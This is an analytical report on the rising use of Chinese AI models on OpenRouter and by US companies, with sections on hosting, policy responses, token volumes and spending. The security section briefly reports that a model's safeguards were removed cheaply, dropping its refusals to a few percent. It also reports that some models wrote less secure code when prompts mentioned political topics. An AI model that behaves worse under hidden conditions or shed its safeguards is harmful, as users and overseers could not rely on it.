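The companies on OpenRouter are also unusual, since they chose a service built mainly to make switching between models easy. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, found that only 6.1 percent of customers buying AI in July paid for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models (Fortune, 2026).

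### US companies and other users

US companies seem to have adopted Chinese models at about the same pace as OpenRouter's users in general. In late 2025, OpenRouter published a study of 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Chinese open-source models rose from 1.2 percent of usage in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 percent in 2025, according to ARY News. These Chinese models averaged 13 percent for the year, about the same as other open models, while closed models had about 70 percent. US companies sent an average of 11 percent of their tokens to Chinese models in the twelve months before February 2026, according to a CNBC article reprinted by Human Progress.

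In August, a commentary in Fortune (2026) put Chinese models at more than 60 percent of OpenRouter's traffic and US models at about 30 percent. If those figures and the 58 percent are right, US companies used Chinese models at close to the typical rate, so customers in China can't have produced the lead by themselves.

CNBC's lower figures for US companies suggest that users elsewhere sent a somewhat larger share of their tokens to Chinese models. For example, if US companies accounted for half of OpenRouter's tokens in late June and sent 46 percent of them to Chinese models, everyone else must have sent about 62 percent to produce the overall 54 percent. The half-and-half split is only an illustration, because these reports don't include US companies' actual share of the traffic.

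Nikkei's figures also measure the lead better than the list of top models. For the week of 22 June, Chinese models led by 4.8 to 1 on that list, but by 1.8 to 1 in Nikkei's figures for about the same week. The list left out roughly 4.6 trillion Chinese tokens and 9.8 trillion US ones. DoNews's later count of the top twenty models in August is also more certain now. Fortune reported that Z.ai has confirmed it built the anonymous Ox Alpha, and with that model counted as Chinese, the ratio that week was 2.8 to 1.

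Usage of Chinese models more than doubled between the end of May and the end of June. Nikkei attributed the growth partly to export controls that the Trump administration imposed in June on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic temporarily suspended both, which gave companies a reason to want an alternative that nobody could withdraw. But Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and it quickly gained a reputation as one of the best open models, so the two causes are difficult to separate.

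### What companies use the models for

Agents probably do much of the work. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, has said that Chinese models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies," according to Yang. A company might send long, routine jobs to DeepSeek and still give its hardest problems to Claude. Because agents resend so much text, DeepSeek could process most of the company's tokens while doing less than half of its tasks.

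The most detailed account of individual companies is a joint report published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which all provided documents and briefed committee staff.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

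Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its AI coding program Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Composer 2 would presumably count as American if models were sorted by their developer's home country, so such a count can miss Chinese technology inside American products.

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had spent at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each of 25 Chinese model families it deployed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A $5,000 threshold is low for a company of DoorDash's size, but that amount would buy about 140 billion tokens at the average prices OpenRouter's customers paid for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in December.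 Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the three companies' uses.

Other companies have said publicly that they use Chinese models. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote on 27 June that shifting to models such as GLM and Kimi, along with other measures, had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half. Uber has acknowledged using Chinese AI internally, according to Nikkei. Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4 after its bills from Anthropic exceeded its payroll, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

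None of these accounts shows that the companies send their requests through OpenRouter. Airbnb's models run on a service provider's computers in the United States, so their tokens are probably missing from the ranking. Including them would hardly change it. If each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries used 29,000 tokens, the average for a request on OpenRouter in early December, the total would be about 0.07 trillion tokens a week, compared with OpenRouter's 235 trillion. Even at ten requests each, Airbnb's total would equal only 0.3 percent of OpenRouter's. This is another reason to think that long agent sessions, rather than customer support, account for most of the Chinese models' tokens.

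### Where the text goes

When a developer chooses DeepSeek's model on OpenRouter, the text they send may go to a server in China or the United States. DeepSeek runs its own models, and American companies such as CoreWeave and Together also run them, using downloaded weights. In the earlier example of the programmer with a failing test, either type of host could receive the company's code. The ranking doesn't separate the two, so it can't show how much text from American users reaches China.

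Until November, OpenRouter usually chose the cheapest host, so a developer who never considered which company hosted the model could have sent confidential code to whichever one charged the least. Anonymous previews are even riskier. Until MiniMax identified Space Bunny Alpha as its own model, users were sending their text to a developer whose name and country they did not know.

The House committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, IANS reported. The text still isn't private, because the American host receives it, and any bias or weakness from the model's training remains. But the privacy risks are very different for a company that runs Qwen on its own servers than for one that sends its customers' messages to Alibaba.

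Hosting also determines who gets paid. Liao points out in *China AI System #4* that open weights do not automatically bring their developer revenue, because customers pay whoever provides a working connection to the model. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. A government measuring the use of Chinese AI by payments to China would miss both companies.

The effect of a ban would depend on these differences. If Washington banned only sending data to servers in China, US hosts could continue to offer the same models. If it also banned American companies from hosting the models or selling access to them, it could enforce the rule against OpenRouter and the larger hosts fairly easily, because they are few and publicly list what they sell. Controlling copies that companies had already downloaded would be much harder. eWeek noted that software has no port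 of entry to block and that a crackdown could push developers toward channels that are harder to monitor. A ban might remove Chinese models from OpenRouter's ranking within days while many companies continued to use them.

### What security evaluations found

The Wire China (2025) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, warned in 2025 of potential security risks in foreign AI systems. The center also warned that growing use of Chinese models was cutting into US developers' lead.

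In 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, identified Z.ai's newest model as the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber operations, according to the House committees' report. In September an American AI developer reported that the model could build complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a computer) without human help. The developer compared the model's ability to that of Mythos Preview, a US model that had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

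The model's safeguards are also easy to remove. It originally refused roughly 95 percent of requests in a safeguard test, but modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report. The committees also cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

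These are serious dangers, but American companies' use of the models does little to cause them. Criminals can download Z.ai's weights whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen. Anyone who has a model's weights can try to retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so a comparably capable American open-weight model would have the same weakness.

The House report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The direct effect on most coding work is probably small, because few programmers mention such topics when they ask an agent to fix a test. But an ordinary evaluation would be unlikely to include these prompts, and a company could miss other conditions that change a model's behavior. Running the model on an American server would not fix these problems.

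A State Department spokesperson raised a broader objection, telling CNBC that Chinese models censor dissent and reflect the Communist Party's ideology, according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. This matters much more for a chatbot that answers questions about history or politics than for an agent that repairs software, which is closer to what most of OpenRouter's traffic appears to be.

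### The complaint about copying

American companies and officials also say that Chinese developers built their models partly by copying US ones through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Many US companies prohibit this without permission. In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of exploiting American models in this way. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major US response to the companies' complaints. In it, the White House promised to help the industry detect distillation and to encourage US developers to share more information.

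In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack on it so far. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it has an interest in making the accusation. The US government provided stronger support on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

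Copying could explain part of the models' quality, but nobody has shown how much. It is a weaker explanation for their low running costs, because a developer can learn from Claude's answers how to solve a coding problem, but those answers don't contain a design for a smaller working memory like the one in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

The debate over a ban was most intense in July. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was showing signs it could ban the most advanced Chinese models, and that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had revived earlier efforts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology.

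Nearly 200 startups and other companies warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*. The signatories, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the software company Proton, have an interest in cheap models, and they made this prediction while arguing against the ban. But Lindy's bills show that the cost of American models can threaten a small company.

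By mid-October the US government had imposed no general ban on Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower responses, including limits on government purchases, technical defenses against distillation and support for American open-weight models. The Commerce Department had not put Chinese developers on its Entity List over distillation. Z.ai was already on the list, which restricts what American companies can export to a foreign firm, but its GLM 5.3 Flash still ranked second on OpenRouter in the 22nd week.

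In November officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The aim would be to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

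Two days later, the House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also proposed an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Composer 2's Chinese base model before an outsider discovered it.

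#### The comparison with Huawei

The committees mainly argue that American companies could become as dependent on Chinese AI as rural telephone carriers once were on Huawei's equipment, which was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees note that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

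The evidence for this kind of dependence is mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. OpenRouter's customers can switch even more easily, often by changing a model's name in their software. The weekly ranking shows them doing so, with Tencent's Hy4 preview losing more than half its usage within three weeks in September. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it if the developer changes the terms for later versions. It would miss later improvements, which matter in a fast-moving field, but it would not face the work of a phone company that has to remove equipment from thousands of cell towers.

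A carrier can find a Huawei radio by looking for it, while a buyer may see no sign that a modified and renamed model came from China. This makes a ban on the models harder to enforce, but it also supports the committees' case for better records. Kristy Loke, a fellow at the research program MATS, told Bloomberg that restricting the models was "very different from the banning of Huawei 5G in 2018," eWeek reported.

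#### The case for an American alternative

People on both sides of the argument can support better American open-weight models. The committees found that the top one placed only tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told The Wire China in 2025 that if US developers were losing potential customers like Airbnb, their approach was not working very well. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to reduce their initial costs, and that China is using state policy and capital to eliminate competition.

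If Montgomery is right, warnings and disclosure will change little unless a US model offers similar value. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) quoted industry experts who called the investigation politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is owned by the Chinese state, but the point about costs is hard to dispute in the case of companies that currently use the cheapest models.

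An American alternative would avoid those drawbacks if it were equally cheap and capable. It would also be easy to introduce on OpenRouter, where OpenAI's Luna gained users within weeks of its price cut. But it would address only the concerns about Chinese control and dependence. Attackers could download the American model and could still download the Chinese ones.

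## AI use that OpenRouter does not see

Most AI use never passes through OpenRouter. According to Yicai Global, the platform's data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that organizations run on their own computers, and consumer apps and websites. In China, usage in all four categories is mostly of Chinese models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models there. Elsewhere, American models are probably used more than Chinese ones in three of the four categories.

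### What each omission hides

A company that uses only one developer's models has little reason to use a router. It can buy directly from Anthropic or DeepSeek and avoid OpenRouter's fee. Because the fee is a percentage of spending, customers of expensive models save the most. At OpenRouter's late-2025 fee of 5.5 percent, a company that spends $1 million a year on Claude Opus 5.5 would save $55,000 by buying from Anthropic. If it did the same agent work on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, even at peak prices, it would spend about $60,000 and save only $3,300 by buying from DeepSeek. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but the incentive to buy directly is still stronger for users of the leading US models.

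Google's API traffic suggests how much American usage OpenRouter misses. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through the APIs for its own models in October, or about 323 trillion a week. All the US models on OpenRouter's list combined processed 17.36 trillion in the week of 12 October. Chinese developers also sell directly, and most of their customers in China presumably don't need an American router.

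Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure sell access to models alongside storage and computing. A bank that already has a contract and a security review with one of them can add a language model without taking on a new supplier. OpenAI's *Changelog* links to guides for using its models through Bedrock and Google Cloud. According to Tunguz, Microsoft expected in early 2026 that more than 250 customers would each process over 1 trillion tokens within a year. Together they would average at least 4.8 trillion tokens a week, about three quarters of OpenRouter's weekly total in early January.

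Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that more than 375 Google Cloud customers had each passed 1 trillion tokens in the previous twelve months, which together is at least 7.2 trillion a week. The real total could be many times higher, since a customer with 50 trillion tokens counts the same as one with 1.1 trillion. US clouds also host Chinese open-weight models, so Chinese models process some of the tokens that OpenRouter does not see. But companies with strict security rules probably favor US models.

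OpenRouter does not count the usage of privately run models. Chinese models probably account for much of this usage, even outside China, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading models. For example, Airbnb's customer support assistant runs on a version of Qwen.

But the developers of closed models can also run them privately, and at least one does so on a large scale. Pichai said in May that Google's internal AI developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. That is over 21 trillion a week, more than the combined total for the listed Chinese and US models on OpenRouter in the first week of June, when the Chinese models processed 14.19 trillion tokens and the US models 3.2 trillion.

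### Consumer apps

The apps with the most users outside China are American. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a recap of its September developer conference, reported a total of 1.2 billion users, and 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) specified that these are weekly active users. Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two counts are not directly comparable, because someone who opens Gemini once a month is in Alphabet's figure but would be missing from most weekly counts.

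Chinese companies also have large consumer apps, including ByteDance's Doubao and the apps for Qwen and DeepSeek, but these seem to be little used in the United States. Rijo cites a June comparison of seven AI assistants there by the measurement company Comscore, in which ChatGPT received 50 percent of the prompts and Gemini 30 percent. The other five, including Claude, shared the remaining 20 percent, so any Chinese assistants among them received less than a fifth of the total. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error, but ordinary sampling error would not be large enough to hide a Chinese lead. Around the same time, US companies on OpenRouter were sending perhaps half of their tokens to Chinese models.

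A billion people chatting may use fewer tokens than a much smaller number of programmers with agents. Suppose each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users sends ten messages a week, and the model processes 2,000 tokens for each message, including the earlier conversation. The weekly total would be 12 billion messages and 24 trillion tokens. In the week to 6 December, OpenRouter handled fewer text requests, 8.16 billion, but 235 trillion tokens. The assumptions are rough, and OpenAI's agents would add a great deal to its total, but token rankings give ordinary chat users very little weight. User numbers are a better guide to which country's AI people talk to.

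### OpenRouter's volume in proportion

The largest figure for comparison comes from China's National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy. Its director, Liu Liehong, put China's usage at 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to the blog post *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (2026). *日均词元调用量增长超千倍* (2026), on the state broadcaster's website 央广网, gives the same number. The two sources differ on daily usage in early 2024, which was about 100 billion tokens according to the broadcaster and 1 trillion according to the blog. The broadcaster's number must be right, because both sources describe the growth as more than a thousandfold, and an increase from 1 trillion to 140 trillion is only 140-fold.

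By August, China's usage had passed 500 trillion tokens a day, according to the headline of the Securities Times' *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. A total this large presumably includes consumer apps and companies' internal systems as well as APIs.

The table shows these figures and Google's, converted to trillions of tokens per week, each next to OpenRouter's total for the nearest week with a known figure.

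| Usage | Date | Tokens per week | OpenRouter's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google's model APIs | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 101 | 7.18 | 14 |
| China, national figure | March 2026 | 980 | 20.4 | 48 |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | About 740 | 36.1 | 20 |
| Google's model APIs | May 2026 | 192 | 36.1 | 5 |
| Google's internal developer tools | May 2026 | Over 21 | 36.1 | 0.6 |
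| China, national figure | August 2026 | Over 3,500 | 69 | 51 |
| Google's model APIs | October 2026 | Nearly 323 | 164 | 2 |

These rows should not be added together. Google's total for all products almost certainly includes its APIs, so both companies would count a request that reaches Gemini through OpenRouter. Some of the DeepSeek traffic on OpenRouter runs on servers in China and may also be included in the national figure.

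The figures also cover different kinds of use. Google's APIs accounted for about a quarter of its tokens in May. Much of the rest came from products such as Search, whose AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Those people wanted to search the web, and few chose a language model. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, written about an earlier total, argued that such numbers mostly reflect computing effort, not real usage or practical value. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to OpenRouter's total, because agents resend so much of the same text.

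OpenRouter is far too small to represent global usage. It processed 146 trillion tokens in the 22nd week, about 4 percent of what China alone had been using each week in August. The Chinese models counted in the lead processed 62.22 trillion, less than 2 percent of that Chinese weekly total.

This does not mean that US models lead worldwide. If all of Google's usage grew as fast as its API traffic after May, it would have reached about 1,250 trillion tokens a week by October, just over a third of China's August figure. For the US to match that figure, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the other American companies would have to account for the rest, and nobody can tell whether they do without their totals. Chinese models may well process more tokens than American ones worldwide. But that lead would come mainly from people and companies in China, who have little access to American models. It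 would therefore be almost no evidence of which models developers choose when they can use any of them, and OpenRouter's data is interesting because it bears on that choice.

#### OpenRouter's growth compared with Google's

OpenRouter is much less marginal than it was a year ago. In late 2025, Google's APIs handled about 14 times as many tokens as OpenRouter. By October 2026 they handled only twice as many, even though Google's traffic had more than tripled. OpenRouter's total then rose to 252 trillion tokens in late November, more than three quarters of Google's October figure.

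Some of OpenRouter's gain on Google may come from differences in what the two companies count. Cache reads made up about 90 percent of the input for DeepSeek's leading models on OpenRouter. If Google leaves cache reads out of its API figure, or if its customers resend less text, OpenRouter is further behind Google in new text than in total tokens. Still, OpenRouter handles half as many tokens as Google's APIs, which is enough for its users' choices to matter commercially, even if those users are unusual.

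### Whether other measures agree

Evidence from outside OpenRouter on the use of Chinese models is mixed. In Ramp's business spending records, 6.1 percent of customers paid for open-source or Chinese platforms, while Chinese models reportedly accounted for 58 percent of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter. Both figures can be right because Ramp counted customers and OpenRouter counted tokens, and a few companies that use AI agents heavily could produce a very large share of the tokens. Ramp's figure could also miss companies that use DeepSeek through Google Cloud or run Qwen on their own machines.

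Chinese models do much better in downloads. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, has said that they account for 41 percent of downloads there. This suggests that developers in many places take Chinese models seriously. It doesn't measure whether they prefer them to Claude or GPT, since nobody can download those. A download also counts the same whether a student tries the model once or a company uses it to serve millions of customers, and automated systems may download the same files repeatedly.

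According to Liu, the securities business of the investment bank UBS believes that customers used to care only about a model's capability but have shifted this year toward value for money. It also says more companies and developers have started to build workflows on Chinese open-weight models. This agrees with the direction of OpenRouter's data, but Liu gives no percentage to compare with the platform's.

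Google's API figures indicate the opposite trend, or at least show that the rise of Chinese models has not stopped American models from growing. Google's share of requests on OpenRouter fell from about 39 percent in September 2025 to about 20 percent in October 2026. Over roughly the same period, traffic through Google's own APIs more than quadrupled, including a 40 percent rise in the last three months. A reader who followed only OpenRouter's rankings might have concluded that developers were abandoning Google.

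Weekly usage of the listed US models on OpenRouter also grew, from 3.29 trillion tokens in the week of 9 March to 18.27 trillion in the week of 23 November, more than a fivefold increase. Usage of the listed Chinese models grew 35-fold over the same period, from 4.69 trillion tokens to 165.94 trillion. Some customers, such as Lindy, replaced an American model with a Chinese one. But most of the Chinese growth must have been additional usage, because even moving all of the US models' March usage to Chinese models would account for only a small part of it.

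### Who chooses a router

Developers who watch prices closely and are willing to switch models are more likely to want a router than those satisfied with one supplier, so OpenRouter's customers are not a random sample of developers.

This selection effect could be very large. Suppose, for example, that 5 percent of the world's API tokens outside China pass through routers, and Chinese models receive 60 percent of them. If Chinese models receive only 15 percent of the other tokens, their overall share is about 17 percent. Router data would then overstate their share by a factor of about 3.5, even if every count was accurate. A larger sample from the same router would not correct this, because the error comes from differences between its users and other API users.

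OpenRouter's data can also leave out part of a single company's AI use. If an engineering team uses Claude under a contract with Anthropic and uses OpenRouter only for cheap bulk jobs, mostly on DeepSeek, the data would omit the Claude use and show a customer that sends nearly all its tokens to DeepSeek.

OpenRouter's unusual customer base is a bigger problem for measuring the size of the Chinese lead than its growth. If the customers had always been equally unusual, a rising Chinese share would still show that something had changed. But the mix of customers may have changed too. Text requests rose more than sevenfold in a year, and free offers such as Qwen3.6 Plus and Space Bunny Alpha probably attracted people who had never used the service. A newcomer who arrives for a free Chinese model raises the Chinese share even if no existing customers change their usage. The best check would be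 to follow only the accounts that were already active in January 2026, which OpenRouter should be able to do easily from its logs.

### OpenRouter as an early sign

OpenRouter's unusual customers may also make its data worth following. Liu considers the numbers a useful reference for trends. A developer on OpenRouter can switch to a better or cheaper model within hours, while a large company may need months for a security review or have to wait until a contract ends. If both care about the same things, large companies will later make the same switches as OpenRouter's customers.

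There is decent evidence that large companies care about some of the same things as OpenRouter users, including price. Pichai said in May that many companies were already exceeding their AI budgets for the year. He also said that the largest users were processing about 1 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, one company would use 7 trillion a week, about a fifth of OpenRouter's total in early June, and would have a strong reason to look for lower prices. Coinbase, Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese models for some of their work.

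China's national figure offers a little more support, but only for overall growth. It rose about 3.6-fold between March and August, from 140 trillion to 500 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter's weekly total rose about 3.4-fold between the week of 16 March and the week of 3 August. The close match may be a coincidence, and it is not evidence about competition between the two countries. But it suggests that rapid growth was not limited to OpenRouter or to people who use routers.

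But companies can also save money with American models. Pichai mentioned the overspent budgets to recommend Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which he said cost less than half as much as comparable frontier models. OpenAI's Luna gained users on OpenRouter very quickly after its price fell by 80 percent. OpenRouter usage is therefore probably a better early sign of demand for cheap, capable models than of demand for Chinese models in particular. Many of the cheap, capable models are Chinese for now, but another round of American price cuts could shift usage on a router toward American models within weeks, before most large companies had switched models.

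Ramp's records could eventually test whether US companies on OpenRouter are early adopters of Chinese models. Those models have accounted for more than 30 percent of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter since February. If other companies are going to follow, the share of Ramp's customers paying for open-source and Chinese platforms should rise well above 6.1 percent over the next year. If it stays near that level while the Chinese share on OpenRouter remains high, OpenRouter's customers are probably just different from other companies.

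## Spending and model capability

Chinese models lead OpenRouter's token ranking, but users spend more on American models. In the week of 23 to 29 November, seven of the ten most-used models by tokens were Chinese. Liu reported that three of the top ten models by spending on "implementation", OpenRouter's term for writing code, were Chinese. Implementation made up 16.2 percent of spending on the platform.

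Neither number is very precise. Seven of the ten places could account for 60 percent of the spending or 95 percent. OpenRouter classifies only a sample of requests by task and leaves out those it can't classify, so the 16.2 percent may be a share of only the classified spending.

### Spending on the whole platform

The cloud-cost company Vantage estimates how much each host earns through OpenRouter. The table gives some of its figures for 27 November, from *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026).

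| Host | Share of tokens | Share of estimated billings |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 4.9% | 26.4% |
| Anthropic | 1.5% | 17.0% |
| Google Vertex | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| Claude Platform on AWS | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| Tencent | 12.5% | 1.0% or less |

A host's billings can include sales of other companies' models. Google Vertex, a cloud service, also sells Anthropic's models. Vantage estimates that Claude Opus 5.5 brought in 33 percent of Vertex's OpenRouter revenue that day, more than any of Google's own models. Many American hosts also sell DeepSeek's models.

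OpenAI, Anthropic, Claude Platform on AWS, xAI and Google's two services appear to have sold only American models, and together they had about 69 percent of the estimated billings. Chinese models therefore had at most the other hosts' share, about 31 percent.

This division is uncertain because the main estimates use list prices and ignore discounts for cache reads, according to Vantage's *Methodology*. Including the discounts cuts DeepSeek's estimate for 27 November from about $975,000 to $84,000, and Google Vertex's from $3.63 million to $1.14 million. This suggests that list prices exaggerate DeepSeek's share.

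The other problem favors American models. Vantage lists Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at twice their normal prices and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 1.8 times, perhaps because it recorded a faster premium service. But even if Vantage had doubled the price of everything the six services sold, American models would still have had about 53 percent of the billings. They therefore very likely accounted for more than half of the billings, although their exact share is unknown.

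OpenRouter's spending data show strong competition among the American companies. On 29 November, customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). Google's share of combined spending on the two companies' models was 51.5 percent, up from 20 to 30 percent for much of October. That figure covers a single day, so Google's lead may not have lasted. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, processed 4.4 trillion tokens in the week to 2 December, about a twentieth of what DeepSeek's leading model processed in nearly the same week.

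### How a model with fewer tokens can earn more

The table below compares DeepSeek's most-used model with Claude Opus 5.5 on their developers' own servers on 27 November. Both sets of figures come from Vantage, with the Opus prices halved to match Anthropic's normal rates. Prices are per million tokens, after cache discounts.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tokens that day | 6.14 trillion | 0.267 trillion |
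| Output's share of tokens | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Average input price | $0.0049 | $0.58 |
| Output price | $0.60 | $20 |
| Average price of all tokens | $0.013 | $0.74 |
| Estimated billings | $80,000 | $198,000 |

DeepSeek's model processed 23 times as many tokens as Opus, but users spent about two and a half times as much on Opus because its average token cost 57 times as much.

The gap in tokens is also smaller without cache reads, which made up 98.6 percent of the DeepSeek model's input and 89.7 percent of Opus's. DeepSeek's model processed about 171 billion tokens of new input and output and Opus about 29 billion, a ratio of roughly 6 to 1 instead of 23 to 1.

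The same split between tokens and money appears within individual companies. On 27 November, GPT-6 Luna processed 49 percent of the tokens on OpenAI's servers but earned 1.9 percent of the revenue, by Vantage's estimate. The most expensive model, GPT-6.2 Astra, processed 6.6 percent of the tokens and earned 69.5 percent of the revenue. The Astra figure may be far off, because Vantage's revenue estimate for OpenAI jumped from $0.65 million on 24 November to $4.72 million the next day on nearly the same number of tokens. But even with Astra excluded, OpenAI's two Sol models earned an estimated 80 percent of the remaining revenue from 24 percent of the remaining tokens.

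Z.ai had a similar pattern on 11 October, when GLM 5.3 Flash processed 39.9 percent of the tokens on Z.ai's servers but brought in only 9.4 percent of the revenue, according to Vantage. The token and spending rankings therefore differ largely because some models are cheaper than others. Chinese models have a larger share of tokens than of spending because most of the popular cheap models are Chinese and most of the popular expensive ones are American.

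### What each developer earns on OpenRouter

Vantage estimated developers' revenue for 26 August, counting only sales through OpenRouter from the developers' own servers, valued at list prices.

| Developer | Tokens (billions) | Estimated billings | Billings per million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,280 | $3,260,000 | $2.55 |
| Anthropic | 176 | $1,350,000 | $7.69 |
| DeepSeek | 876 | $598,000 | $0.68 |
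| Z.ai | 575 | $493,000 | $0.86 |
| Moonshot | 74 | $360,000 | $4.85 |
| Xiaomi | 1,610 | $290,000 | $0.18 |
| Tencent | 1,030 | $217,000 | $0.21 |
| MiniMax | 181 | $90,000 | $0.50 |

OpenAI and Anthropic together billed about $4.6 million, three times as much as DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. The gap in the developers' income was probably larger. Customers bought another $1.73 million of Claude usage through Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic presumably receives much of that. When an American host sells DeepSeek's open-weight model, DeepSeek may receive nothing.

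These amounts are far higher than what customers paid because they leave out cache discounts, which would reduce both DeepSeek's and OpenAI's billings for that day by about 90%. The discounts hardly change the ratio between the two companies, but they could change other ratios, since customers of some models reuse more text.

The Chinese developer Moonshot processed about a fourteenth as many tokens as Tencent but billed two thirds more in total. Its billings per token were almost two thirds of Anthropic's and well above OpenAI's. Some Chinese developers can therefore sell tokens at high prices, although Moonshot sold relatively few on this day.

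### Falling revenue per token

Weekly spending by OpenRouter's customers rose 7.6-fold between the week of 5 January and the week of 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Paid tokens rose 44-fold, so the average price of a paid token fell by 83 percent.

This fits Asplund's outside estimate that OpenRouter's own revenue per token, which depends on those prices, has fallen about 60 percent since March. The two percentages cover different periods, but both falls are large.

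Average prices can fall because developers charge less or because customers move to cheaper models. Data from Vercel, an American cloud company that runs a competing router called AI Gateway, point to the second cause. The average price per token on AI Gateway fell 13.6 percent in July, but Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) calculates that it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. Total spending still rose by 37 percent, and the number of tokens rose by 59 percent.

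The shift toward cheap models also included American ones. About 85 percent of the tokens that OpenAI added on AI Gateway in July went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. The average price of an OpenAI token there fell to 58 percent of its June level.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models in areas such as scientific reasoning, programming and tool use, and combines the results into an "Intelligence Index" from 0 to 100. Liu reported that at the end of November, none of the top ten models on this index was Chinese. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked 11th, 18 points behind the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

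The 18-point gap is more informative than the rank, because a few companies with several models each can fill a top-ten list. But it doesn't mean that Kimi fails 18 percent more of a company's tasks. An index uses many hard problems because easy ones wouldn't distinguish between strong models. If most of a company's work is easier than the tests, the two models could do it almost equally well. The index also doesn't include price, which matters a lot to someone running an agent all day.

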